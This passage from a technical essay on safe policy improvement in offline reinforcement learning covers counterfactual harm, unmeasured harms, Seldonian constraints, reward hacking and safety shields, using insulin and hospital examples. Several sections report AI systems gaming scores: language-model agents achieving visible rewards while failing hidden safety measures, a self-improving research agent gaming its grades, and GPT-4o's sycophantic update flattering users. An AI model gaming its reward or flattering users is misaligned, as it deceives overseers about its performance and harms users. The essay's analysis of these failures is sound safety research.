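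Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a known causal model detailed enough to give each patient's outcome under both actions. In a model of the drug aripiprazole built from randomized trials, a dose slightly below the one that maximized the average effect reduced harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. If such models are right, a small reduction in the average effect can sometimes prevent most of the harm.

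They also show why risk aversion is no substitute. An assistant manages an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it for a certain $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens. An assistant that penalizes variance never chooses the trade, even though the trade cannot hurt the investor. Maximizing the average of the worst 10% of outcomes would also favour cancelling, since that average is about −$76 for the original investment, −$66 with the trade and $80 after cancelling. An SPI-style rule that requires the assistant to at least match the original investment on both the overall average and the worst-10% average does better, because it allows the trade and rules out cancelling.

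Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, do without a known causal model. They give a value u_g to saving someone who would otherwise have died and a loss u_l to killing someone who would otherwise have lived. Leaving aside the cost of the treatment, treating everyone is then worth

u_g × (rise in the survival rate) − (u_l − u_g) × (fraction harmed)

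If u_g and u_l are equal, the second term disappears and a trial is enough to decide. If u_l is larger, in keeping with the medical principle "do no harm", the decision also depends on the fraction harmed. In the example from Richens and colleagues, a trial of either treatment would show survival rising from 50% to 80%, which is consistent with harm to anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. With u_g = 1 and u_l = 3, the value of treating ranges from 0.3 if no one is harmed to −0.1 if 20% are.

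Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the rule whose largest possible loss relative to a reference policy is smallest. The choice of reference can determine which rule that is. In this example, the cautious rule is to treat nobody if the reference is a hospital that treats nobody, since treating could be worse by 0.1, and to treat everyone if the reference is a hospital that treats everyone. When they applied the method to an invasive heart test, the resulting rules varied substantially with the weights and the reference policy.

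### Disputes over counterfactual harm

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They defend ordinary decision theory, in which only the actual outcome matters. Critics worry about cases like the one above, where a hospital that refuses the treatment because it might kill up to 20 patients in 100 will lose 50 instead of 20. Nobody knows beforehand which patients the treatment will kill, so a patient who only wants to survive has no reason to prefer treatment 1 to treatment 2.

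Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast counterfactual harm with *interventionist* harm, which relies only on quantities that experiments can measure. Under the interventionist definition, a new treatment is harmful if its average utility is lower than the old one's. SPI uses essentially this comparison, with return as the utility.

Another objection concerns consistency. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine three options for tuberculosis, with six possible outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

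| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, checking each time that the change helped at least as many patients as it harmed, would leave most patients worse off than with no treatment.

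This happens because the check counts people and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Sawant and Stensrud say they carefully constructed the example to produce the effect. A hospital that compared every option with no treatment would avoid the problem, for the same reason that a fixed reference stops the slack from accumulating over repeated updates. Still, the example shows that "harms no more people than it helps" is an unreliable rule for a series of updates.

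Defenders of counterfactual harm reply that the choice of values belongs to the decision-maker. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) derives such utilities from a set of axioms and argues that statisticians should not dictate which ones people adopt. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sawant and Stensrud note that when there are only two possible outcomes and harm and benefit have equal weight, both approaches recommend the same treatment. Their recommendations can differ when somebody gives harm extra weight, which is an ethical choice. A hospital might do so because it is responsible for deaths it causes in a way that it isn't for deaths from the disease, but it would still lack the data to apply that weighting exactly.

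Recent methods try to control harm anyway. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) caps the probability that a new patient does worse under the learned rule than under the default. The candidate controller would pass a 5% cap, since it harms at most 3% of patients, but so would a rule that treats a random 5% of people, however bad the treatment is. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to sequences of decisions by estimating the harm at each logged decision and subtracting a penalty from the recorded outcome. This estimate requires an assumption about how a patient's outcomes under different treatments are related, and by Kallus's result, outcome data alone cannot confirm that assumption.

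A simpler option is to limit how often the severe event occurs. *Policy learning under constraint* (2026) aims to maximize the average of a main outcome while controlling the probability of a named adverse event. For the insulin controller, the hospital could require that no more than 1% of months contain a severe event. The candidate's rate is 3%, so it fails this requirement however much the two groups of patients overlap, and a trial can measure that rate directly. The hospital has to name the event in advance and record it, but doesn't have to decide how many points a hospital stay is worth.

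## What about harms the return does not measure?

A hospital can limit the rate of a severe event only if somebody records those events. Premise 3 is that the measured return already covers the harms that matter. The SPI guarantee can't support this premise because it applies only to the return.

Treat a policy's true value as its measured return minus H, the average harm that nobody measures, in the same units. Write Δρ for the change in performance from the baseline to the new policy and ΔH for the change in unmeasured harm. When the guarantee holds, Δρ is at least −ζ, so

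change in true value = Δρ − ΔH ≥ −ζ − ΔH

The guarantee does not limit ΔH, the change in unmeasured harm under the new policy. The new policy can happen to reduce that harm, but it can also increase it by more than the gain in return.

Suppose a hospital wants to learn when to send patients home. It scores each stay on the patient's condition at discharge and the number of days in bed. A learned policy sends some patients home earlier and gains 0.5 points per patient. Some of them fall ill again and go to other hospitals, which don't share their records. These readmissions rise from 4% to 7% of patients. If each one does as much harm as losing 20 points, the unmeasured harm rises by 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 points per patient. The net change is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so patients are worse off on average even though the new policy satisfies the SPI inequality with no slack.

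More data do not help. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the hospital adopts the new policy if a one-sided test at the 5% level finds that it increases the return.

| Patients under each policy | Typical lower bound on the gain | Chance of adopting the policy | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.66 | 17% | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 72% | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | nearly 100% | −0.1 |

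The test works correctly, because the return does rise. As the hospital collects more data, it becomes more certain of the gain and more likely to adopt a policy that harms its patients.

Choosing the policy with the highest return can also favour a policy that does unmeasured harm. Suppose another policy gains 0.3 points through better physiotherapy and leaves readmissions at 4%. That gain would be a true improvement, but the learner would choose early discharge because it gains 0.5 points.

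### Constraints on harms the user can name

If the hospital could obtain the missing records, it could forbid a rise in readmissions directly. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose a general framework for doing this, which they call Seldonian after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user names one or more undesirable behaviours, and the algorithm has to satisfy a separate constraint for each:

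Pr( gᵢ ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ

Here gᵢ measures how far the returned policy exceeds the permitted amount of behaviour i. As in the frequentist version of SPI, the probability is over random draws of the data. The algorithm tries to maximize its main objective within these constraints and returns "No Solution Found" if it can't meet them.

They give two reasons for not simply adding a penalty to the reward. With limited data, an ordinary learner may produce a policy with a lower return than the old one, so a penalty doesn't ensure that the new policy avoids the harm. It is also hard to know how large the penalty should be.

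Their reinforcement learning algorithm compares the new policy with the old one. If a bad outcome scores −1 and its absence scores 0, then

g = probability of the bad outcome under the new policy − probability under the old policy

The user needs to recognize the bad outcome in a record but doesn't need to know which policies cause it. *AI Safety*, a UMass web page about the framework, gives the example of a medical researcher who looks through blood sugar traces and marks the ones that fall dangerously low.

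Thomas and colleagues regard earlier SPI methods, including the held-back test and SPIBB, as special cases in which the only undesirable behaviour is a drop in the main objective. They conclude that those methods are unsuitable for problems where the undesirable behaviour and the main objective don't align perfectly. Early discharge is such a problem. If the hospital used the readmission records and a constraint at δ = 0.05, it would adopt the early-discharge policy at most 5% of the time.

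As with a cap on severe events, the hospital doesn't have to assign a weight to each harm. If none of the named harms increases, their weighted total doesn't either, and ΔH in the inequality above then includes only the unnamed harms.

It can be hard to show that a policy meets this constraint, though. A policy that leaves readmissions at exactly 4% meets it, but a hospital using a test at the 5% level will approve that policy only about one time in twenty, because the data rarely show that the rate hasn't risen at all. Even if a policy reduces readmissions to 3%, the hospital needs about 4,200 patients under each policy for an 80% chance of approving it. Allowing a small increase would make approval easier, but the user would again have to say how much harm is acceptable.

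### Low and high blood sugar in a simulated patient

Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on the insulin formula with the correction factor CF and the carbohydrate ratio CR. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The main experiment simulated one adult who ate three meals of random size at random times each day. The existing policy picked CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15 at random each day, so the logs were varied enough to use. The learner could replace these ranges with any of 27 narrower pairs of ranges.

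The return penalized the squared distance of blood sugar from a target of 108 mg/dL, twice as heavily below the target as above it. The constraint counted only the penalty below the target, and the algorithm had to keep the probability of increasing that penalty under 5%. The algorithm divided δ among its tests of the 27 options. Its designers call it "quasi-Seldonian" because it used t-tests. They compared it with an ordinary learner that chose the option with the highest estimated return, without any constraint.

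Each algorithm had 200 trials, with between five days and a year of data. The ordinary learner often chose a policy that increased low blood sugar, even though its return penalized this. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such a policy, though it sometimes changed the policy after one month of data and always did after about five months. In shorter runs with all ten of the simulator's adults, its failure rate stayed well below 5%.

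This is good evidence for the constraint, but it is a weak test of Premise 3. The ordinary learner's failures became rare after about 75 days of data, so they came mainly from noisy estimates. A harm missing from the return would have persisted however much data the learner had.

In a more relevant result from the paper's supplement, the simulated patient spent more time than before with *high* blood sugar, above 180 mg/dL, under both algorithms. Thomas and colleagues agree that this is undesirable but point out that "it is not the behavior that we instructed the Seldonian algorithm to avoid". They then ran 32 trials with a constraint on time spent above 180 instead. The algorithm returned "No Solution Found" every time, which was correct because each of the 27 options either increased that time or lowered the return.

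The first version of the guarantee therefore held even though another harm, high blood sugar, increased. A doctor might accept this trade-off, since low blood sugar is usually the more urgent danger. But the improvement depended on leaving high blood sugar out of the constraints. The algorithm reduced both harms when it started from a worse range of settings, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

The Seldonian constraint is still relative to the old policy, though the framework could also allow an absolute limit. Thomas and colleagues explicitly exclude "undesirable behavior that the user never considered" from the problem they address.

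### A guarantee for every recorded signal

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, apply the same idea to methods that copy the baseline. The logs contain several reward signals, such as progress towards a goal and damage along the way. The new policy has to satisfy

Pr( ρₖ(new) > ρₖ(baseline) − ζ for every signal k ) > 1 − δ

The user also gives each signal a weight, and the algorithm maximizes the weighted total among the policies it allows. Badly chosen weights may cause the algorithm to miss an improvement, but they shouldn't make any recorded signal much worse than it was.

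The method extends Soft-SPIBB, which gives each state a budget for uncertain changes. The new policy must stay within that budget and, according to a model fitted to the logs, do at least as well as the baseline on every signal in every state. Without the second condition, the learner could gain on one signal by giving up another. If there is only one signal, maximizing the return already meets this condition. Adding signals requires little extra data, because the margin of error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

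Satija and colleagues tested the method on 100 random ten-by-ten grids in which about 30% of the squares were pits. One signal gave 1,000 points for reaching the far corner and took away one point for each step that didn't reach it. The second took away one point for each action in a pit. The researchers varied the weights, the quality of the baseline and the number of logged trajectories, from 10 to 2,000. A run failed if the new policy did worse than the baseline on either signal.

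A learner that only maximized the weighted total failed often, however much data it had. This is a milder form of the early-discharge problem, because the data recorded the pits but the weights could make them count for little or nothing in the total. A learner with the extra condition but no budget also failed often when data were scarce, but less often as the data grew. Multi-Objective SPIBB kept its failure rate under the 10% target at suitable budgets, as did a version of the held-back test with a bound for each signal.

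The theorem again guarantees little at these settings. The permitted loss on each signal follows the same formula as for the repaired Soft-SPIBB, with V_max in place of G_max. With γ = 0.99, the strictest budget in the main comparison, ε = 0.01, permits a loss of V_max. A budget of 0.1 permits ten times V_max, more than any two policies can differ by. The condition also uses values from the fitted model, so Scholl and colleagues' objection to the original Soft-SPIBB theorem may apply here too.

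The second experiment used intensive-care records from 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One signal was +100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The other subtracted 10 points for any treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data for patients in a similar condition. The table gives estimated results on held-back records.

| Policy | Survival return | Penalty for rare treatments |
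|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary learner, survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB, survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Ordinary learner, equal weights | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB, equal weights | 86.8 | 2.5 |

When the only goal was to maximize survival, the ordinary learner doubled the penalty for rare treatments, and Multi-Objective SPIBB didn't increase it. The ordinary learner's estimated survival return was 97.7 out of a possible 100, which is hard to believe for patients this ill. Satija and colleagues warn that the estimates are only a substitute for testing the policies on patients, and that none of the policies is ready for use in intensive care.

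With equal weights, the ordinary learner did as well as the constrained one. The paper calls this a rare case in which a simple sum works, and such weights are hard to find in general. Still, much of the improvement here came from deciding to count rare treatments at all.

The policies also differed in their use of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Satija and colleagues sorted patients into 750 groups by condition, and in 722 of these the usual practice was to give no vasopressor. The survival-only learner recommended a vasopressor in 562 of those 722 groups, and Multi-Objective SPIBB with equal weights did so in 93.

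The method needs a finite list of states and data from a single known baseline, and it protects only what the recorded signals measure. A penalty for rare treatments is an unusual signal because it discourages any unfamiliar conduct, so it could also reduce some harms that nobody listed.

### When a better score cannot mean a worse result

A user wouldn't need extra constraints if raising the measured return could never reduce the true value. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) work out when this holds. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the functions are *unhackable*, and raising one never lowers the other.

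In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the measured reward gives one point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the robot will prefer cleaning only the attic to cleaning the other two, which together are worth more to the owner. If the measured reward gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the measured reward while lowering the total value to the owner.

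But this holds only if the robot never chooses at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails, while another always cleans the kitchen. The coin-tossing policy has a higher average measured reward (0.5 compared with 0) but a lower average true reward (0.5 compared with 1), so allowing random choices makes the reward hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is true in general. If every policy is allowed, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in exactly the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's performance is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small shift in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. A policy that gives every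 action some probability can be shifted slightly in any possible direction.

Looking only at policies with high measured returns doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose performance is within a fixed distance of the best possible one. The policies that satisfy the SPI inequality form such a set, provided that the best policy scores above ρ(baseline) − ζ. By the same reasoning, if the baseline gives every action some probability, the measured and true rewards rank policies differently, and neither reward scores every policy the same, then some small change to the baseline raises the measured return and lowers the true value. Baselines that give every action some probability are also the ones from whose logs a learner can learn most about the alternatives.

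The result is less severe for a finite list of policies, such as the 27 insulin options. For such a list, there is always an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but the reward the user measures may still be hackable. To check, the user would have to rank the listed policies by their true value, and with that ranking they could pick the best policy without using the measured reward.

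Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it counts policies that score badly but do enormous good, even though a learner is unlikely to come across them. For example, a program learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way. They also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes starting from measured rewards that are reasonable stand-ins for the true one.

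Under the resulting definition in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), hacking occurs when the measured reward is correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, but the policy that maximizes the measured reward has a lower *true* return than the reference policy. With the baseline as the reference, this is the SPI comparison using true return instead of measured return. This definition is more useful for judging Premise 3 because it ignores harmless disagreements. But a user can't apply it without some information about the true reward, which the logs may not contain.

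Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often learning a higher score increases an unmeasured harm. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan (2026) gave language models text versions of simple grid tasks with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Even before training on the tasks, the models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on the hidden measure. Training them on the visible reward widened the gap between the two.

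Unmeasured harm can also fall when a system is selected for a higher score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an AI agent whose software was repeatedly rewritten, with selection for higher grades. In tests on 38 held-out combinations of programming task and context, the original agent gamed the score in 55% of them, a later version in 39% and a still later one in 32%, although the grade never measured this behaviour. The researchers could not identify which changes were responsible. ΔH can thus be positive or negative, and the measured score doesn't show which.

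### An update that testers liked less than users did

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) traces the problem partly to the model's training rewards. OpenAI believed its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping this behaviour in check. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

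Before releasing the update, OpenAI compared it with the existing model. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on OpenAI's post, thought the biggest mistake was trusting these results over the testers. OpenAI later acknowledged that the testers had noticed something its other measurements had missed.

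This was not an SPI test, and OpenAI doesn't say how much the scores improved. In one respect its evidence was better than an SPI test's, because OpenAI tried the new model on real users instead of estimating its performance from another model's logs. But a larger A/B test with the same measurements would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the update.

OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but the tests didn't capture it. A constraint on sycophancy might have stopped the release if someone had written a reliable measure of it beforehand. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, announced that the company had withdrawn the update and would let more users test models before deployment. It also promised broader evaluations to help find problems other than sycophancy.

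## What if the baseline is itself unsafe?

An exact copy of the baseline satisfies the SPI inequality with no slack, however much harm the baseline does. Premise 4, that the baseline's conduct is acceptable, therefore needs support from outside the guarantee. If the premise is false, the baseline's flaws can carry over to the new policy, both because the baseline's level of harm is the standard for comparison and because SPIBB copies the baseline's actions where data are scarce.

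### Flaws that the comparison accepts

In the grid experiments by Satija and colleagues, the task set an absolute limit of two steps in pits per episode, but a new policy counted as a failure only if it did worse than the baseline. Some baselines were 90% random choice and 10% optimal policy. If such a baseline spent eleven steps in pits, a new policy that spent ten and reached the goal as quickly counted as a success.

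A policy that is biased against a group can also pass the comparison. Suppose a hospital has limited rehabilitation places for heart patients. Its staff have long been more likely to refer patients from a larger group, which makes up 80% of patients, than patients with the same symptoms from a smaller group. The return is a recovery score from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall average | Gap |
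|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 50 | 66 | 20 |
| Move places to the larger group | 73 | 44 | 67.2 | 29 |
| Improve care for the larger group only | 74 | 50 | 69.2 | 24 |
| Share places by need | 69 | 62 | 67.6 | 7 |

All three new policies beat the baseline on average, so an SPI test with enough data accepts any of them, including the one that leaves the smaller group six points worse off. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* that maximizing the overall average from logged data can widen gaps between groups in this way.

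The hospital could require each group to do no worse than under the baseline. That would rule out moving places to the larger group. If the requirement allowed no slack, it would also rule out sharing places by need, because the larger group would lose a point. A separate guarantee for each group therefore protects the larger group's existing advantage and makes the bias harder to correct.

Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, assume that a discriminatory policy may have produced the logs, and their standards don't depend on that policy. One of their rules limits how far the groups' average results can differ. If the limit is 10 points, the baseline fails and only sharing by need passes. A policy that gave both groups 50 would pass too, so they offer another rule, which picks the policy under which the worse-off group does best.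 Leaving group membership out of the data doesn't remove the bias, because other data, such as a patient's address, can stand in for it.

They also prove that if the learner may choose any policy, including one that uses group membership, at least one policy achieves both the highest overall average and the best possible result for the worse-off group. The hospital faces a conflict between these two goals because its places are limited.

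### Flaws that SPIBB copies

Suppose an insulin controller often gives too much insulin when the patient has a stomach illness and can't keep food down. In that state, it gives the full mealtime dose 70% of the time, half the dose 20% of the time, a quarter 9% and nothing 1%. Two years of logs contain 12 such mealtimes. The patient got the full dose at eight of them and had severe low blood sugar after three of those eight.

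With a threshold of 50 cases, no dose has enough data in this state, so SPIBB copies all four of the baseline's probabilities, and the new controller also gives the full dose 70% of the time. Three severe lows in eight cases are a warning, but SPIBB does not use the estimated values of rare actions, as Nadjahi and colleagues note.

The variant of SPIBB that can lower a rare action's probability but never raise it doesn't help here. Every action in this state is rare and the probabilities must add up to 1, so the variant must also copy the baseline. SPIBB could shift probability from the full dose to the half dose only after 50 cases of each, and at this rate 50 half-dose cases would take about 42 years to accumulate.

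Dangerous situations are often rare in logs because a reasonably good controller keeps patients out of them. Laroche and colleagues describe SPIBB as falling back on the baseline when it has too little data. But the engineers who designed the baseline may have seen just as few cases of a rare illness, so the baseline may be least reliable where SPIBB depends on it. The guarantee still holds in those situations because the new controller is no worse than the old one.

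### Removing risky actions before learning

Galesloot and colleagues object that SPI does not bound the actual safety of the policies it returns. They add that SPIBB needs a safe baseline to fall back on because it doesn't always improve on the baseline. They propose computing a shield from the logs and applying it to both the baseline and the new policy.

The user lists the unsafe states and the target states, and specifies which transitions are possible. The method then estimates the probability of each transition, with a range of plausible values on either side:

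margin = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of times the logs show that action in that state, and δ_T is the failure probability δ divided by the number of possible transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true transition probabilities lie within their ranges.

The method then computes the worst-case chance of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one. Target states score 1 and unsafe states score 0. An action's score is the lowest average score its next states can have within the ranges, and a state's score is the score of its best action. The method finds the scores that satisfy these rules in every state at once. An action's worst-case risk is 1 minus its score, and the shield removes the action if that risk exceeds a threshold θ.

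Suppose a manufacturer pools logs from many patients and finds 4,000 mealtimes during a stomach illness. The unsafe state is a severe low, and a patient who avoids one at that meal recovers. There are 1,000 possible transitions in the whole model, δ is 0.1 and θ is 0.2. (The published method also adds a few prior cases to the counts, which this example leaves out.)

| Dose | Baseline probability | Cases | Severe lows | Worst-case risk | Shielded baseline |
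|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.70 | 2,800 | 700 | 29% | 0 |
| Half | 0.20 | 800 | 40 | 13% | 0.555 |
| Quarter | 0.09 | 360 | 9 | 14% | 0.445 |
| None | 0.01 | 40 | 0 | 35% | 0 |

The shield removes the full dose because it is dangerous, and "none" because 40 cases are too few to rule out danger. The method divides their combined probability of 0.71 equally between the two remaining doses. SPIBB then runs as usual on this shielded baseline instead of the original. Without the shield, SPIBB could have put 99% of the probability on the full dose if that dose had the highest estimated return.

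Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield allows has a true risk of at most θ, provided the safest available actions follow it. The improvement guarantee now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline. If the shield removes a risky action that earned a lot of reward, the new policy may earn less than the original baseline did.

### Results in four simulated tasks

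Galesloot and colleagues applied the shield to SPIBB and to DUIPI, the method that lowers the value of uncertain actions.

| Benchmark | Task | States | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | Reach a goal and avoid five traps | 50 | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken | Reach the waterfall's edge without going over | 26 | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake | Cross a slippery 8×8 grid and avoid the holes | 64 | 0.2 |
| Pacman | Cross a 7×7 maze and avoid two randomly moving ghosts | 117,649 | 0.01 |

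(The random MDPs have 100 states in the main text but 50 in the tables and the appendix.) For each amount of data, they did 1,000 runs, each time generating logs, learning a policy and computing its true performance. They reported the average over all runs and over the worst ten, or 1%.

With small datasets, the shielded methods generally did better than the unshielded ones, and the gains were usually larger in the worst runs. The biggest difference was in Pacman, where the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative return. With little data, neither kind of policy reached the goal, but the shielded ones avoided the holes while the unshielded ones took unsafe actions. With large datasets, both kinds of method performed about equally well.

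This is good evidence that a shield can stop SPI methods from inheriting harmful actions. The baselines had many such actions for the shield to remove, since they chose at random half the time in three of the tasks and, according to the paper's formula, 95% of the time in Wet Chicken. The shielded methods also had the list of unsafe states and the map of possible transitions, which the other methods lacked.

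The evidence about safety is less direct, because Galesloot and colleagues judge safety mainly by the sign of a policy's average return. In all four tasks, unsafe states have negative rewards and safe states never do, so a policy with a negative average must sometimes reach an unsafe state. But a policy with a positive average may reach one too. If the goal scores 1 and a hole scores −1, a policy that falls into a hole 30% of the time and otherwise reaches the goal averages 0.4 before discounting.

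The reward already penalized the harm, so the unshielded methods could also learn to avoid it with enough data. These experiments therefore test Premise 4 but not Premise 3. A shield might help even more when the reward omits the harm.

In some tasks, the shielded baseline performed worse as the dataset grew. The threshold θ stayed fixed while the margins narrowed, so the shield allowed more risky actions. With small datasets, some of the protection therefore came from the wide margins rather than from θ, which at 0.2 permits a one-in-five risk of disaster.

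### When no action passes

The theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. If a state has none, the method picks the action closest to the threshold, along with any others whose risk is within a small distance of it. In the random MDPs, many actions carry some risk of ending in a trap, so some states probably have no safe action.

An action may also fail because there is too little data on it. In Pacman, θ is 0.01, so any action that might lead straight to a collision needs a margin below one percentage point. By the formula above, that takes about 15,000 observations of the action in that state, even if the whole failure probability of 0.1 were assigned to a single transition. Pacman has 117,649 states, so the shield probably relied mostly on its fallback rule, which the theorem doesn't cover. The results are still impressive evidence for the algorithm,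 but they don't support its guarantee.

The fallback rule can also preserve an unsafe practice. In the insulin example, if the logs contained only the full dose and no dose, neither would meet the 20% threshold. The method would choose the full dose because its worst-case risk is 29%, compared with 35% for no dose. The full dose caused 700 severe lows and giving no dose caused none, but the baseline used the full dose so often that its margin is much narrower.

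*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision. The program learned by trial and error and updated the shield as it went. It found an imperfect route early on, and the shield kept it there because the unexplored alternatives looked riskier. A more optimistic shield, which assumed the lowest plausible risk, let it explore further. The researchers conclude that a more cautious shield doesn't always lead to a safer policy.

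### Risk that accumulates

The threshold limits the risk of each action from the present state onward and doesn't count risks the policy has already taken. Suppose every step offers an action with a 10% chance of disaster, and a completely safe course is always available afterwards. With θ at 20%, the shield allows the risky action at every step. A policy that takes it ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of disaster. The policy is still "θ-safe" as Galesloot and colleagues define the term, because the term describes individual actions and not total risk.

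*RECREG* (2026) fixes this by giving each step its own risk budget. If the risk limit for the whole episode is 5%, the first step could get 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The learned policy may act only if switching to a backup policy afterwards would keep the remaining risk within that step's budget; otherwise the backup policy takes over. The proof requires the backup policy to meet the 5% limit from every starting state, so a user still has to find a policy that is already safe enough.

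A shield that looks only a limited number of steps ahead can miss dangers that come later. In another task, Brorholt and colleagues gave an agent a choice between two roads, each 100 steps long, one safe and the other more rewarding but dangerous. When the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, the final policies ended in an unsafe state 40.1% of the time. When it looked 100 steps ahead, they never did, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

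All these methods also depend on the list of unsafe states. If the list omits dangerously high blood sugar, the shield may allow only doses that are too small.

### Is the status quo a fair reference?

A defender of SPI can reply that a new policy should not have to meet a standard that the existing one fails. If doctors and patients accept a controller that causes severe events in 1% of months, it seems arbitrary to ban another with the same rate. Comparing a policy with the baseline also avoids having to know limits in advance, a requirement that Satija and colleagues call the major limitation of methods with fixed constraints.

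This defence is strongest when the people who bear the risk know about it and have accepted it. Patients in the smaller group at the heart hospital may never have known that staff referred them less often. People may also have accepted a 1% rate only because no better controller existed, and that reason no longer applies once one does. In some uses of SPI, nobody has accepted the baseline. Laroche and colleagues say SPI is typically useful when engineers train a policy in a simulator and then run it in its real environment. Such a baseline has no record of use that people could have accepted.

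A stronger defence is that replacing a bad policy with a less bad one reduces harm. Suppose 10,000 patients use a controller that gives each of them a 10% chance of a severe event each month, and a new one would lower that to 6%. The hospital's limit is 1%, which neither controller meets. Refusing the new controller for that reason would lead to about 400 more severe events a month. If the hospital has no other option, it should switch.

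The hospital would need evidence, beyond the SPI guarantee, that severe events become less frequent. Switching can also delay the adoption of a better controller. Suppose the new controller will stay in place for five years once installed, but a third one with a rate of 2% will be ready in six months.

| Choice | Severe events over five years |
|---|---|
| Install the 6% controller now | 36,000 |
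| Wait six months, then install the 2% controller | 16,800 |

If the hospital could replace the 6% controller after six months, switching twice would be best, with 14,400 events. The case for accepting a less bad policy therefore depends on being able to replace it.

### Safer than before and safe enough

The 6% controller is safer than its baseline but not safe enough. A controller can also meet the 1% limit and be less safe than its baseline. For example, if the baseline causes severe events in 0.2% of months and the new controller causes them in 0.8%, the new one is within the limit but causes them four times as often. A hospital has good reason to apply both tests and, if it can, reject both the 6% and the 0.8% controllers. If it has to keep using some controller and none meets the limit, it can still use the comparison to choose one in the meantime, but that doesn't make the chosen controller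 safe.

An absolute threshold is usable when someone can name and record the harm, someone with the authority has set a limit, and at least one available policy can meet it. The hospital also needs enough data to show that a policy meets the limit. Satija and colleagues explain how an SPIBB method could certify a fixed limit by adding the predicted gain to the baseline's estimated performance and subtracting the possible error. If the baseline leaves the patient outside the target range for 6 hours a day, and the method predicts a gain of 1.5 hours with a possible error of 0.5 hours, it would certify a limit of 5 hours but not 4. In practice, this error at the usual settings is often larger than any possible gain.

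Sometimes no policy can meet a fixed limit on risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) points out that in some states every action carries a large risk. Its shield compares each action with the safest one available in that state and, at one setting, blocks any action more than twice as risky. If the safest action has a risk of 0.1%, the shield blocks one with a risk of 0.3%, which a fixed limit of 0.5% would allow. If the safest has a risk of 30%, the shield allows risks of up to 60%. This standard doesn't depend on what the baseline does, but it is still relative and can permit a great deal of harm.

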